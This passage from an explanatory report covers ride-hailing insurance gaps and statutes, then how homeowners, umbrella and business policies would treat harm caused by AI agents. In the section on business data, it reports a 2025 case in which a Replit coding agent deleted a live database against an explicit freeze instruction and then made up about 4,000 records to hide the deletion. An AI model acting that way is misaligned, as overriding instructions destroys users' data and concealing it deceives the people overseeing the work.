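A different problem arises when a driver is waiting for rides on several apps, such as Uber and Lyft, because both companies' policies are primary. Colorado's sharing rule addresses this only vaguely. California's law gives the ride-hailing insurer the sole duty to defend in Period 1, but doesn't settle which insurer must defend when there are two.

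### Sharper exclusions and optional endorsements

Personal insurers removed the ambiguity from their policies and then sold some of the cover back. In October 2015, ISO issued endorsement PP 23 40, which kept the old exclusion for a "public or livery conveyance" but extended it to any time an insured is logged in as a driver, "whether or not a passenger is 'occupying' the vehicle", according to Rough Notes' *Mind the Gap*. Many insurers attached this or similar wording to every policy. In 2018, ISO moved it into the main personal auto form.

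Drivers could then buy one of two endorsements. PP 23 45 restores cover in Period 1 only, and PP 23 41 restores it in Periods 1 and 2. Both apply to liability, medical payments, uninsured motorists and damage to the driver's own car. ISO offered no endorsement for Period 3 and left that period to the ride-hailing companies' policies. A driver who bought PP 23 45 could still have too little collision cover in Period 2, on the way to a pickup.

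The early prices were low. USAA announced a Colorado pilot for Period 1 at about $6 to $8 a month, or $72 to $96 a year, Insurance Journal reported. Commercial cover cost $5,000 to $7,000 a year, although it also covered the rides themselves. USAA's price almost matched Pinnacle's estimate for a Denver driver who added 1,000 miles a year, but was less than a tenth of its estimate for one who added 15,000. A flat charge of $8 a month could therefore work only if most buyers drove occasionally. Later quotes ranged from $20 a year to a 25% surcharge on the whole policy.

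Availability was patchy, and terms varied between insurers. In Massachusetts in 2017, only five personal insurers would extend cover to Period 1. McNulty's *Transportation Network Auto Endorsements* compared insurers' versions about six years after ISO's forms appeared. One stopped all cover when the driver accepted a ride. Another stopped liability cover at that point but kept paying for damage to the car. A third covered the driver throughout, including with a passenger in the car. McNulty, who helps run an insurance agency in Ohio, made a chart of these differences for his own staff, and a driver comparing policies without such help would have had a hard time.

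### What happened without a mandate

Some of this improvement would have come without a statute. The largest companies advertised $1 million of cover for Periods 2 and 3 across most of the country when only a few states had ride-hailing laws. They also offered collision cover during rides, which the model bill did not require. Erie Insurance was selling an endorsement for all three periods in Indiana by January 2015, before that state had a ride-hailing law.

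But companies and insurers also acted under pressure. Uber announced its contingent Period 1 cover one week before a California regulatory hearing on the subject. USAA's pilot began the month after Colorado's Period 1 requirement took effect, and Metromile started selling its California endorsement when AB 2293 was already law. It is hard to know how much of this would have happened without legislators' interest.

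The statutes made the clearest difference in Period 1. Before them, Uber and Lyft offered only contingent cover for that period, and personal insurers had no reliable way to obtain log-on times. The laws made the cover primary and gave insurers access to the log-on times. They also made the sharper exclusions less dangerous. If ISO had excluded all logged-on driving and there had been no mandates, an injured pedestrian would have depended entirely on whatever cover each company chose to buy.

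### Were the limits high enough?

AB 2293 required a study of the insurance limits it set. State regulators found that the limits had fully covered 97% of ride-hailing claims, according to Fox and Hounds Daily's *California Legislature should be cautious about disrupting the ridesharing balance* (2018), which argues against raising them. The regulators were less satisfied, because the limits did not always cover the most severe 3% of claims. Most of those claims involved a passenger in the car, where the limit was already $1 million.

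The figure counts claims rather than dollars, so it gives little indication of how much money the worst-injured victims lost. But it suggests that the low Period 1 limits were not causing many shortfalls. The Massachusetts data on ordinary injury claims also suggest this, and the state's regulator found no court cases in which the Period 1 minimum was at issue, according to its report for 2017.

However, those minimums are fixed in dollars, while the minimums for ordinary drivers are rising. In 2025 California doubled the minimum cover private motorists must carry for one person's injuries to $30,000. It will rise to $50,000 in 2035, the same amount the model bill requires for a ride-hailing driver waiting for a ride request.

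### Drivers who remained outside the laws

The laws did much more for people injured by drivers than for the drivers themselves. According to NAIC (2023), most states still don't require collision or comprehensive cover in Period 1, so a waiting driver who wrecks their own car gets no payout unless they bought an endorsement. Uninsured-motorist cover was also incomplete. California required it only while a passenger was in the car, and the 2017 study identified the other periods as a potential gap.

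People who deliver food or parcels had a larger gap in cover. AB 2293 defines a ride-hailing company as one that connects passengers with drivers, so as passed it did not apply to a company that connected only restaurants with couriers. ISO's definition has the same limit. A courier waiting for an order was therefore in roughly the same position as an Uber driver in 2013. It was unclear whether an old livery exclusion applied, and no ride-hailing statute required other cover. McNulty found that some insurers excluded all deliveries from their ride-hailing endorsements, some covered them in part, and others sold a separate form for deliveries.

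Legislators and insurers wrote their definitions around carrying passengers, the activity that had caused the public argument. As a result, the same driver could have quite different insurance when carrying a passenger at six o'clock and delivering a pizza at seven, even with the same car and phone.

### Insurers' losses

The companies' insurers had to price a business with almost no claims history, and some charged far too little. James River, which insured Uber, announced in October 2019 that it would cancel the account at the end of the year. Barlyn (2019), in *Why James River Insurance Dumped Uber Account*, reports that the insurer had just set aside another $50 million for Uber losses from 2016 and 2017. Its chief executive said that "in some years, we mispriced the risk."

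James River had reasons besides mispricing to leave the Uber account. By 2019 it had raised its prices and considered the account well priced. It cited a new California law on when gig workers count as employees, which it expected to change its claims. Uber had also added tens of thousands of drivers and moved into food delivery and freight since James River first insured it.

Theodorou (2024) writes in *Transportation Network Company Insurance* that insurers generally charged too little and kept too little in reserve. Uber and Lyft now keep part of the risk in captives, which are insurance companies owned by the business they insure. The mandate to carry insurance thus didn't guarantee that outside insurers would want to sell it at a stable price. The mandate worked partly because the companies were large enough to insure themselves.

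### Cost to riders and the retreat from $1 million

Uber and Lyft told California legislators that mandated insurance took 45% of a typical Los Angeles fare in May 2025, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 371* (2025). Lyft put the average in California at $6 a ride, twice the national figure. The companies supplied these numbers while lobbying for lower limits. The numbers also cover all required insurance, most of which has nothing to do with Period 1, so they don't show what closing the original gap cost.

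The companies' main target was the $1 million of uninsured-motorist cover. Theodorou, who favours lower limits, cites Uber data suggesting that high limits attract large claims. Where the limit was $100,000, 96% of personal auto claims settled for less than $100,000, compared with only 56% where the limit was $1 million. Lawyers look up policy limits before making demands, which may explain part of the difference, but the comparison doesn't establish that the injuries were equally serious.

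California's SB 371 cut the uninsured-motorist cover required for ride-hailing to $60,000 per person and $300,000 per accident from 1 January 2026. The Assembly passed it 77 to 0, as part of an agreement that also gave drivers the right to unionise. The $1 million of liability cover did not change, so a passenger with $300,000 in losses can still collect all of it if their own driver caused the crash. If an uninsured driver caused it, the ride-hailing policy now pays $60,000, down from $300,000.

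Some of the difference moves to other insurers. The California Assembly Committee on Insurance's *SB 371* (2025) analysed an earlier draft of the bill, with limits of $50,000 and $100,000, and estimated that about 40% of claims would exceed them. It expected passengers' own auto policies to pay much of the excess, which would raise premiums for ordinary drivers. This works against the 2014 firewall, which was meant to stop personal policies from subsidizing ride-hailing. Passengers who don't own a car may have no auto policy to cover the excess.

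The new law states that savings are intended to benefit riders and drivers, but evidence of whether they do will take time. Regulators must report average fares by February 2027 and study the new limits by the end of 2030. Colorado, by contrast, expanded its insurance requirements. The Colorado General Assembly's *Rideshares And Uninsured Motorist Insurance Coverage* (2022) describes a 2022 act requiring uninsured-motorist cover during rides for the first time. The state's current limits are $200,000 per person and $400,000 per accident.

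In July 2026 NCOIL extended its version of the model bill only until that year's annual meeting, with amendments from Mississippi senator Walter Michel pending. NCOIL's *Model Act to Regulate Insurance Requirements for Transportation Network Companies* (2026) shows that the amendments would cut the Period 2 minimum from $1 million to 50/100/25. A pedestrian with $300,000 in losses, hit by a driver on the way to a pickup, could then collect only $50,000 from a minimum policy. The amendments would also protect the company from most lawsuits unless its own gross negligence or crime had caused the harm, so the pedestrian would usually have only the driver to pursue for the other $250,000.

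## Would a homeowners, renters or umbrella policy cover harm done by a personal agent?

The standard homeowners policy has no wording specific to AI agents, so an insurer has to apply the policy's general terms. Auto insurers, by contrast, eventually rewrote their policies to address ride-hailing apps.

The current standard form for owner-occupied houses is the 2022 edition of ISO's *Homeowners 3* (2021). ISO's renters form has the same liability section. Roughly 40 jurisdictions have adopted the 2022 edition, while California, Texas, Florida and several others still have the 2011 one. Many insurers write their own variations. Under ISO's form, the insurer pays a liability claim only if the victim suffered bodily injury or damage to tangible property, an accident caused the harm, an insured owes the damages, and no exclusion applies.

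### Physical harm, financial loss and deleted files

Suppose an agent controls the thermostat in a rented flat and turns off the heating during a freeze. A pipe bursts, causing $30,000 of damage to a downstairs neighbour's belongings and $12,000 to the flat. If the renter was careless in giving the agent that control, the insurer should pay the neighbour's claim. It can refuse the landlord's claim, because the policy excludes damage to property that an insured rents, unless fire, smoke or an explosion caused it.

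Most of an agent's mistakes cause no physical damage. It might book a friend's flight for the wrong day or miss the deadline for a relative's grant application. The form doesn't cover these purely financial losses, and it also excludes liability under most contracts. If an agent agrees to buy a $9,000 sofa and the user backs out, the form won't cover the seller's claim, because the loss is financial and arises from a contract.

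Deleted files are a harder case because the form defines property damage as "physical injury to, destruction of or loss of use of tangible property" and doesn't state whether data is tangible. Courts have mostly decided that it isn't. The same form covers the household's own personal records, up to $2,000, even when they exist only as software, but this gives a claimant only weak support because that cover is in the property section, which doesn't require the property to be tangible. The claimant has a better argument if the deletion leaves a computer unusable, since a computer is tangible and the definition includes loss of use.

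Some insurers define bodily injury more narrowly than ISO's "bodily harm, sickness or disease". A renters form in the Oklahoma Insurance Department's *HS 00 04 OK 10 14* (2022) leaves out emotional distress unless it results from a physical injury. Under that wording, the insurer probably would not have to pay a claim by someone who became ill with anxiety after an agent sent them threatening messages.

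### Accidents and the people insured

ISO's form covers harm from an "occurrence", which it defines as an accident, but it doesn't define "accident". Suppose an agent unlocks the front door for a courier while the family dog is loose, and the dog bites the courier. The user deliberately gave the agent control of the lock but didn't intend anyone to be hurt. In most states, that lack of intent to harm is enough to make the bite an accident, although some courts instead ask whether the act itself was deliberate.

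The exclusion for intended harm applies to injury "expected or intended by an 'insured'". An agent isn't an insured, so its goal shouldn't matter. A user who tells an agent to harm someone loses cover, even if the injury differs from the one they intended. A user who left the agent in control of the lock after two similar bites might also struggle to persuade a court that the third was unexpected.

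Besides the policyholder and resident relatives, the policy insures some students and young people in the household's care. An unmarried partner or a flatmate isn't a relative. If they share the household's agent and a victim sues them, the policy neither defends them nor pays. Verisk's *2025 Year in Review* lists an optional umbrella endorsement for additional household residents, which insurers could use to fill this gap. (Verisk is ISO's parent company.)

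An agent can also repeat one mistake many times, for example by sending the same dangerous recipe for a cleaning product to 20 neighbours. Under the form, injuries from repeated exposure to substantially the same harmful conditions count as one occurrence, so the insurer could argue that all 20 victims must share a single limit.

### What counts as a business

ISO's 2022 form defines four kinds of activity as a business:

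- a "trade, profession or occupation", whether someone pursues it "on a full-time, part-time or occasional basis"
- leasing the mineral rights of an insured location
- "home-sharing host activities", such as renting out a room through Airbnb
- "any other activity engaged in for money or other compensation", with four exceptions

The most important exception is for activities that brought no insured more than $5,000 in total compensation during the 12 months before the policy period began. The threshold was $2,000 in the 2011 edition, ISO's *Homeowners 3 Special Form*. The other exceptions are for unpaid exchanges of day care, day care for relatives, and volunteers who receive only their expenses.

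The $5,000 threshold doesn't apply to a trade, profession or occupation, even an occasional one. A person who sells $3,000 of furniture in a year is therefore running a business if the sales count as a trade, but not if they count as an "other activity". The form has no test for telling the two apart. If every small sale counted as a trade, the $5,000 exception would cover very little, so the seller has a decent argument that the wording is ambiguous.

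The threshold also fits badly with software that can start selling things quickly. Someone whose policy began in January might set up an agent to resell used goods in February and take in $20,000 by November. Their compensation in the 12 months before the policy began was zero, so unless the reselling is a trade, it stays within the exception until renewal. It is also unclear whether "total compensation" means receipts or profit. An agent that buys goods for $5,500 and sells them for $6,000 has exceeded the threshold if receipts count, but is well below it if only the $500 profit does.

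If an activity counts as a business, the form excludes injury and damage "arising out of or in connection with" it. The exclusion applies to any business an insured engages in, including a salaried job. It also applies to the whole household, so if a customer of one spouse's business sued the other spouse, neither would have cover.

ISO makes an exception for an insured under 21 who has a part-time or occasional business and no employees. Software isn't an employee, so a teenager whose agent arranges a hundred lawn-mowing jobs could still qualify.

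### How courts have drawn the line

Older policies often excluded "business pursuits" with little explanation, so courts had to work out what the phrase meant. In *Home Insurance Co. v. Aurigemma* (1965), a New York court looked for continuity and a profit motive. The person had to do the activity customarily, as an occupation, and do it to earn a living or make a commercial gain. Courts in many other states adopted the test and generally applied it to sidelines as well as main jobs.

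Even when a policyholder clearly had a business, such as paid babysitting, courts disagreed about whether the policy covered accidents during ordinary housework. In *Gulf Insurance Co. v. Tilley* (1967), hot coffee from a percolator burned a baby in the policyholder's paid care. A federal court in Indiana found that the policy covered the accident because making coffee is a normal household activity. In *Stanley v. American Fire & Casualty Co.* (1978), a child in paid care fell into hot coals in a fireplace while the policyholder was making lunch. Alabama's Supreme Court ruled for the insurer. It reasoned that the relevant activity was the failure to supervise the child, and that supervision was part of the job.

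Both policies had an exception for activities ordinarily incident to non-business pursuits. ISO's 2022 form has no such exception and extends the exclusion to any act or omission involving a duty owed because of the business, "regardless of its nature or circumstance". The argument that succeeded in *Tilley* would therefore be harder to make today. The words "part-time or occasional" also weaken the continuity requirement, at least for a recognised trade. The two-part test is still useful for deciding whether a small money-making activity is a trade.

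### An agent that earns money between errands

Someone who tells an agent to "make some money when you're not busy" is likely to have a business under either the test or the form. The agent may look every day for bargains to resell, which provides continuity, and the user wants a profit. Spending only five minutes a month on it doesn't help the user avoid this result.

By contrast, if someone asks an agent to clear out the garage and sell what the family no longer needs, an insurer would find it difficult to call that a trade. A household selling its own old belongings usually gets back less than it paid and stops when the garage is empty. The proceeds will also often be below $5,000.

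Coverage is least certain when an agent starts selling without a clear instruction. The exclusion applies only to a business that an insured "engaged in" or that someone conducted from an insured location. A user who didn't know about the sales can reasonably argue that they weren't engaged in a business, and if the agent runs on a technology company's computers, it isn't obvious that the business was conducted from the user's home. The argument gets much weaker once the user notices the money and keeps it.

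Even if the user clearly runs a business, the insurer has to connect it to the harm. The connection is plain if an agent gives a buyer bad safety advice about a product. It is less clear if the user gave the agent unrestricted access to their email for both family and business messages, and it sent a neighbour a dangerous instruction about a shared boiler. The careless act was granting the access, which served both purposes. The neighbour would say that the mistake concerned a boiler and had nothing to do with business. The insurer could use the reasoning in *Stanley* to answer that the user's real failure was not supervising a business tool. The neighbour's argument seems stronger, since the business created no duty to the neighbour. The user's position would be riskier if the neighbour were also a customer.

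### Buying back some business cover

A household can add a home business endorsement to its homeowners policy. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Home Business Insurance Coverage HO 07 01 03 22 Contract Analysis* (2025), only the policyholder and resident relatives may own the business, they must run it from the home, and it may have up to three employees. PropertyCasualty360's *Standard Homeowners Endorsements Discussed Part 9* (2024) gives a limit of $250,000 a year in gross receipts. With an agent's help, a family could reach that limit without hiring anyone.

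The endorsement covers injuries from the business's products, accidents during its operations, and defamation and similar claims. The limit for products is the same as the homeowners policy's liability limit. The limit for all other business liability is twice the combined limits for liability and medical payments, so a household with limits of $300,000 and $5,000 would have $610,000 for the year. But the endorsement excludes professional services, so a freelance accountant or IT consultant whose agent gives bad advice needs a separate professional liability policy.

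### Defamation and breaches of privacy

The basic homeowners form doesn't cover defamation or require the insurer to provide a lawyer for a defamation suit, because a damaged reputation is neither bodily injury nor property damage. An optional endorsement, HO 24 82, adds cover for "personal injury", which insurers use to mean a list of legal wrongs such as false arrest, wrongful eviction, libel, slander and publishing material that violates someone's privacy.

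PropertyCasualty360's *Personal Injury Coverage Analysis HO 24 82* (2022) explains that the endorsement covers social media posts, text messages and emails. It also pays for a defence, even against a groundless suit. The limit for each offence equals the policy's ordinary liability limit.

An important exclusion for an agent that writes messages removes cover for false statements made "by or at the direction of an 'insured' with knowledge of its falsity". PropertyCasualty360 gives the example of a policyholder who accuses a neighbour of theft. The policy covers an honest mistake, but not an accusation the policyholder makes knowing that nothing is missing. When an agent invents an accusation that the user never sees, no insured knows that it is false, so the exclusion shouldn't apply. It might apply if the user read the draft, knew it was wrong and let the agent post it.

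Cover also depends on when the agent first published the statement. If it posted an accusation in December and repeated it in February, a policy that began in January wouldn't cover the claim, but the previous year's policy might if it had the same endorsement.

The endorsement has its own business exclusion, with the same exception for people under 21. In PropertyCasualty360's examples, a teenager who accidentally maligns a competitor in an advertisement for a small business is covered, but an older self-employed influencer who does the same is not. If an adult lets an agent post to both friends and customers from one social media account, the insurer will probably ask which audience the post was for.

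### Where the 2026 umbrella form is broader

An umbrella policy pays above the limits of a household's other policies and can cover some claims that those policies don't. ISO revised its standard umbrella form in 2026. PropertyCasualty360's *Circular Tracker 7/15/2025* (2025) reports that ISO was implementing the revision in 29 jurisdictions.

For someone with an agent, the umbrella policy's biggest advantage is that it covers defamation and privacy claims without an endorsement, as PropertyCasualty360's *Personal Umbrella Liability Policy DL 98 01 05 26 Contract Analysis* explains. If no other policy applies, the umbrella insurer defends the claim and pays everything above a deductible, often $250, up to the policy limit. The umbrella's exclusions for these claims are also slightly narrower than those in HO 24 82. For example, it doesn't specifically exclude personal injury liability that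 an insured took on in a contract.

| | 2022 homeowners form | 2026 umbrella form |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation and privacy | Only with an endorsement | Included |
| Damage to rented property, except by fire, smoke or explosion | Excluded | Excluded only if a contract requires the insured to insure it |
| Income threshold for miscellaneous paid activities | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Business and professional services | Excluded | Excluded, apart from some business use of a car |
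| Deleted data | Not covered unless it counts as tangible property | Same |
| AI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The renter whose agent caused the burst pipe could therefore ask the umbrella insurer to pay for the landlord's $12,000 in damage. After a $250 deductible, the insurer would pay $11,750, unless the lease required the renter to insure the flat.

The previous umbrella form set the business threshold at $2,000, according to *Business Def Comparison* (2024). A household with the 2022 homeowners form and the older umbrella form could therefore earn $3,500 from a hobby and be covered under the homeowners policy but not the umbrella. The reverse can now happen in a state that keeps the 2011 homeowners form but adopts the new umbrella form. The homeowners insurer could treat the same hobby as a business, while the umbrella insurer would have to pay above the deductible.

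The new umbrella form also contains exclusions written for particular technologies. It defines online platforms for ride-hailing, deliveries and home-sharing. According to PropertyCasualty360, it excludes accidents while a driver is logged in to a ride-hailing app, like ISO's personal auto form, and treats delivery apps the same way. It has no similar exclusion for harm that occurs while a person's AI agent is running, so an insurer has to show that the harm was connected to a business.

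### When an agent loses its owner's money

Liability insurance doesn't reimburse a user whose own agent falls for a scam or buys the wrong thing, and the property section of the homeowners form offers little help. Even if an insurer accepted that a scam was theft, the form limits cover for money to $300 and excludes virtual currency.

Some insurers sell home cyber endorsements. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, an article from the Big "I", a trade association for independent insurance agents, lists cover for cyber-attacks, extortion, online fraud and the response to cyberbullying. Verisk also planned new cyber options for ISO's homeowners programme in 2026. Terms vary, but this cover generally applies only if someone has attacked or deceived the household.

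Suppose a fake online shop tricks an agent into paying $1,200. That looks like online fraud, and an endorsement covering such fraud with a $500 deductible would pay $700. The insurer might object if its wording requires that a person be deceived, since the fraudster may never have communicated with anyone in the household. The user could reply that the shop deceived them through the software they were using, much as a forged email does. Insurers could avoid this dispute by stating whether they cover fraud against an agent.

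If the agent misreads a request for one chair and orders ten, the endorsement's fraud and cyber-attack coverage would not apply, because nobody has attacked or deceived the agent. The user would have to rely on the shop's returns policy, a refund from the agent's maker or a dispute with the bank.

Banking rules may not help much. US law limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, but it generally treats payments by a person to whom the consumer gave a card or password as authorised until the consumer tells the bank otherwise. How that rule applies to software is unsettled. In September 2026, a group of banks including NatWest, Bank of America and Capital One reported that consumers worry about agents buying the wrong thing or overspending and don't know who would protect them (Howcroft, 2026, *Banks Warn AI Shopping Bots Raise Scam, Fraud and Data-Privacy Risks*). The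 banks also warned that agents may steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection.

### Have insurers excluded AI from personal policies?

ISO does not appear to have filed an AI exclusion for homeowners, renters or personal umbrella policies. Verisk's review of 2025 mentions generative AI endorsements for various commercial lines, and its plans for 2026 include more of them for small-business, farm and cyber policies. The plans' section on personal policies has no AI exclusion. One of the commercial forms, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), changes only general liability policies.

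Some individual insurers have gone further by filing homeowners forms in some states that exclude personal injury arising from AI-generated content, according to the Big "I" article. The article summarises a webinar by Insuraviews, which analysed more than 40,000 forms that insurers filed with state regulators between 1 January and 21 April 2026. It doesn't name the insurers or states, and an insurer that files a form may never use it. Homeowners policies accounted for only 178 of the exclusion filings, on all subjects, compared with 5,498 for commercial umbrella and excess policies.

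An exclusion of this kind would make HO 24 82 much less useful to someone whose agent writes their messages. It would not affect the burst pipe or the dog bite, because those involve property damage and bodily injury. A household that bought defamation cover a few years ago may need to check at each renewal whether it still covers what an agent writes.

If a personal policy has no AI exclusion, its cover for AI agents is "silent", meaning the policy neither expressly includes nor excludes them. This helps a policyholder when an agent causes a physical accident at home, because the insurer needs some other exclusion to deny the claim. It doesn't help with lost money or deleted files, which the policy wouldn't cover even if a person had caused the loss.

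### Dana's claims

This example assumes that Dana, the designer who sells refurbished lamps, has ISO's 2022 homeowners form with a $300,000 liability limit. Her lamp business took in $12,000 in the year before the policy began. The table shows what her insurers would pay with the basic policy alone and with one addition at a time.

| Dana's cover | Harm A: customer's burns ($80,000) | Harm B: false accusation ($40,000) | Harm D: deleted files ($15,000) |
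|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners policy alone | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| With the HO 24 82 endorsement | $0 | $40,000 | $0 |
| With a 2026 umbrella and a $250 deductible | $0 | $39,750 | $0 |
| With a home business endorsement | Probably $80,000 | $0 | $0 |

Harm A involves a bodily injury and an accident, so the claim fails only because of the business exclusion. Dana sells lamps regularly and for profit, and the agent gave the wiring advice to a customer. If she had taken in only $4,000 in the previous year, she could argue that the lamps were a hobby within the $5,000 exception, and the homeowners insurer might have to pay the full $80,000. The insurer would reply that refurbishing and selling lamps is a trade, even if an occasional one. With the home business endorsement, the remaining risk is that the insurer calls wiring advice a professional service, but that objection would be weak because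 Dana isn't an electrician and the advice came with a product.

Harm B arose from a household dispute, so the business exclusion shouldn't apply. Dana didn't know the accusation was false, because she neither wrote nor read it. She needs either the endorsement or the umbrella, and without one of them she would also have to pay her own lawyer. If her insurer had added an exclusion for AI-generated content to HO 24 82, the policy carrying that endorsement would pay $0.

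The homeowners insurer can refuse the claim for Harm D because the files probably aren't tangible property. It doesn't need to decide whether the agent, which nobody had given a task, was acting for the household or the business. ISO's form also covers up to $5,000 of damage to other people's property even if the insured isn't legally liable, but that too applies only to tangible property. The outcome could change if the agent had also disabled a neighbour's storage drive for a week, because the neighbour would have lost the use of a physical object. The insurer would then have to argue about whether an agent with no task was doing business.

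## What do business policies cover when they say nothing about AI?

The business exclusion allows Dana's homeowners insurer to refuse to pay the lamp customer who suffered burns. Any insurance payment would have to come from a business policy instead, and many of those don't mention AI. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers absorbed AI losses under general liability, professional liability and cyber policies because the wording didn't exclude them.

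This silent coverage is shrinking. ISO has offered US insurers generative AI exclusions for general liability policies since January 2026, and thousands of policies carried one by September, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). Another article by Rosanes that month, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, says most insurers' policies still don't mention AI. If a policy has no AI exclusion, its cover depends on wording that insurers wrote with human mistakes in mind.

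### One agent and three policies

A general liability policy covers accidental injury, property damage, and wrongs such as defamation. Under ISO's standard form, the injury or damage must happen during the policy year, but the victim can sue later. An insurer that adds an AI exclusion in 2027 may therefore still have to pay claims for injuries that happened in 2026.

Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, also called professional liability cover, pays when a client loses money because of a mistake in the policyholder's services. Technology firms buy their own version. E&O policies usually cover only claims that clients make during the policy year, so a new exclusion can remove cover for a mistake made the year before.

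Directors and officers (D&O) insurance protects the people who run a company when investors, regulators or others accuse them of running it badly. In private companies it often protects the company as well.

Suppose a property management firm has all three policies and none of them mentions AI. Its AI agent answers tenants, keeps the building owners' accounts and tracks deadlines.

| What the agent does | General liability | E&O | D&O |
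|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly tells a tenant that a boiler is safe to relight, and the tenant suffers $90,000 of burns | Probably pays | Usually excludes bodily injury | Usually excludes bodily injury |
| Misses a deadline for raising a shop's rent, which costs the owner $60,000 | Doesn't cover purely financial loss | Probably pays | Probably doesn't pay |
| Deletes an owner's accounts, which cost $20,000 to rebuild | Excludes lost data | Probably pays if the firm's service includes keeping accounts | Probably doesn't pay |
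| Makes so many errors that investors lose $500,000 and sue the directors, who had promised that staff checked its work | Doesn't cover purely financial loss | Probably doesn't pay | Probably pays, unless the directors lied |

Even the tenant's claim could fail. General liability policies for firms that give advice often have an endorsement excluding professional services. If the general liability insurer considers the boiler advice a professional service, it can refuse the claim, and the E&O insurer can refuse it because the tenant suffered a bodily injury. A human employee's bad advice could cause the same dispute. But the firm might have told its rent clerk never to discuss boilers, while an agent may answer whatever tenants ask.

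Liability policies also don't pay for damage to the policyholder's own data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database after being told to freeze all changes, then made up about 4,000 records to hide the deletion. A business that loses its database this way can use its liability policies only if the loss harms someone else, who then makes a claim against it.

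Silence about AI probably matters least in D&O policies, because the claim concerns what the managers did. The broker Aon says D&O insurers now look more closely at how boards oversee AI (TechInformed, *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises*). Managers who exaggerate their company's use of AI have less protection. US securities regulators took action against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for such exaggeration. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that D&O policies have long excluded deliberate false statements, whatever the subject. Many insurers still pay for a defence until a court finally decides that the manager was dishonest.

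### Can an agent's decision be an accident?

Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warns that most general liability and technology E&O policies were written on the assumption that a human makes the decisions, so they may not clearly cover a loss from a system that acted without human input at the time. A general liability insurer could also argue that the loss wasn't an accident because the agent chose to act.

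As under a homeowners policy, the policyholder can answer that no insured intended or expected the harm. In *Liberty Surplus v. Ledesma & Meyer* (2018), a construction company's employee sexually abused a student at a school where the company was working. The student alleged that the company was careless in hiring and supervising the employee. California's Supreme Court held that the company's carelessness could count as an accident under its general liability policy, even though the employee acted deliberately. If that reasoning covers an employee's crime, it should probably also cover a choice made by software. The argument could be weaker in some other states, where courts focus on whether the insured's own act was deliberate, because a business deliberately switches its agent on.

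An insurer could also argue that the firm expected the harm because it knew the agent's error rate. If an agent answers 10,000 customers a year and the firm's tests show that one answer in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, the firm can expect ten dangerous answers a year. But a delivery company knows that some of its vans will crash, and insurers still treat each crash as an accident. The insurer's argument would be stronger if the firm had received complaints about one particular answer and left the agent running.

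The number of accidents an insurer counts can matter as much as whether there was an accident at all. Lyons describes an AI vision system on a production line that passes an entire defective batch before anyone notices, leading to thousands of identical claims. Suppose 1,000 defective products each cause $2,000 of damage, and the manufacturer's policy has a $1 million limit and a $5,000 deductible for each accident. If the bad batch is one accident, the insurer pays about $1 million of the $2 million loss. If each failure is a separate accident, the insurer pays nothing, because every loss is below the deductible. With a smaller deductible or larger individual losses, the manufacturer might prefer to count each failure separately.

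### Is the agent providing a professional service?

Under an E&O policy, the policyholder has to show that the mistake occurred in the kind of service the policy describes. An older case, *Marx v. Hartford* (1968), gives some guidance. An employee in a doctor's office poured benzine instead of water into a steriliser and started a fire. Nebraska's Supreme Court looked at the nature of the act rather than the title of the person who did it, and decided that filling a steriliser was not a professional service because it took no medical skill.

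Many courts have since used this approach, and it should generally help businesses that use agents. An agent that prepares a client's tax return is doing an accountant's work, even if no accountant works on the return, but an agent that orders the accountant's stationery is not.

The insurer may still have an argument from the policy's definitions. Some policies cover mistakes by the insured or by any "person" for whom the insured is responsible, and software is not a person. The accountant can answer that failing to check the return was their own mistake. That answer is weaker if the firm openly sells a service in which nobody checks the agent's work, although the firm could still have been careless in designing the service.

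In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a US judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Many E&O policies exclude fines. The same mistake could also lead a client to claim for a lost case, and a lawyer's E&O insurer would have difficulty refusing that claim on the ground that filing a brief is not a professional service. Leung and colleagues use the case as an example of how professional cover for invented citations depends on the policy's wording unless the policy expressly addresses AI.

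Ordinary businesses may have no policy that covers purely financial losses caused by AI. Jake Moffatt's loss from the Air Canada chatbot's mistake was purely financial, so a standard general liability policy wouldn't cover his claim. A professional liability policy might not either, because an airline explaining its own fares isn't obviously providing a professional service. Ropes & Gray treats such losses as falling between existing types of policy.

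Professional liability (E&O) insurers seem to be moving quickly away from policies that don't mention AI. The broker Willis found that between January 2025 and January 2026 these insurers went from unstated assumptions about AI to either express AI cover or absolute exclusions (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*).

### When employees bring their own agents

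TechInformed cites an estimate from the security company Netskope that 47% of people who use generative AI use personal AI apps for work. An employer may not learn that an employee uses one of these apps until the app's mistake leads to a claim.

The agent isn't an insured, so cover under the employer's general liability or E&O policy usually depends on whether the employee was doing their job. An employee who uses a forbidden tool may still be doing their job. If a bookkeeper uses a personal agent to reconcile a client's accounts, the bookkeeper is still trying to do the work the employer pays for. But if the same agent defames a hotel while arranging the bookkeeper's holiday, the employer's insurer has no reason to pay. The hardest case is an agent that alters the client's accounts overnight without any request from the bookkeeper. The insurer could argue that nobody was working, and the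 client would answer that the agent had access to the accounts only because of the bookkeeper's job.

If the bookkeeper counts as an insured under the employer's policy, the insurer normally has to defend them as well as the employer, and generally can't sue them to recover what it pays. If the insurer decides that the agent was acting outside the bookkeeper's job, the bookkeeper loses both protections. Their homeowners insurer can then refuse coverage too, because its business exclusion applies to salaried work.

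An employer can also lose cover by describing its use of AI inaccurately. Ropes & Gray reports that some insurers now require policyholders to disclose their AI use and controls as a condition of cover. Even if the policy doesn't mention AI, a false answer on the application may let the insurer refuse a claim or cancel the policy back to its start date. An employer might give a false answer without knowing it, for example by saying that its staff use only approved tools.

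Leung and colleagues looked for insurance against "shadow AI", meaning AI that staff use without their employer's approval. They found no product that publicly offered cover for it and several that excluded it.

### Deleted data and broken computers

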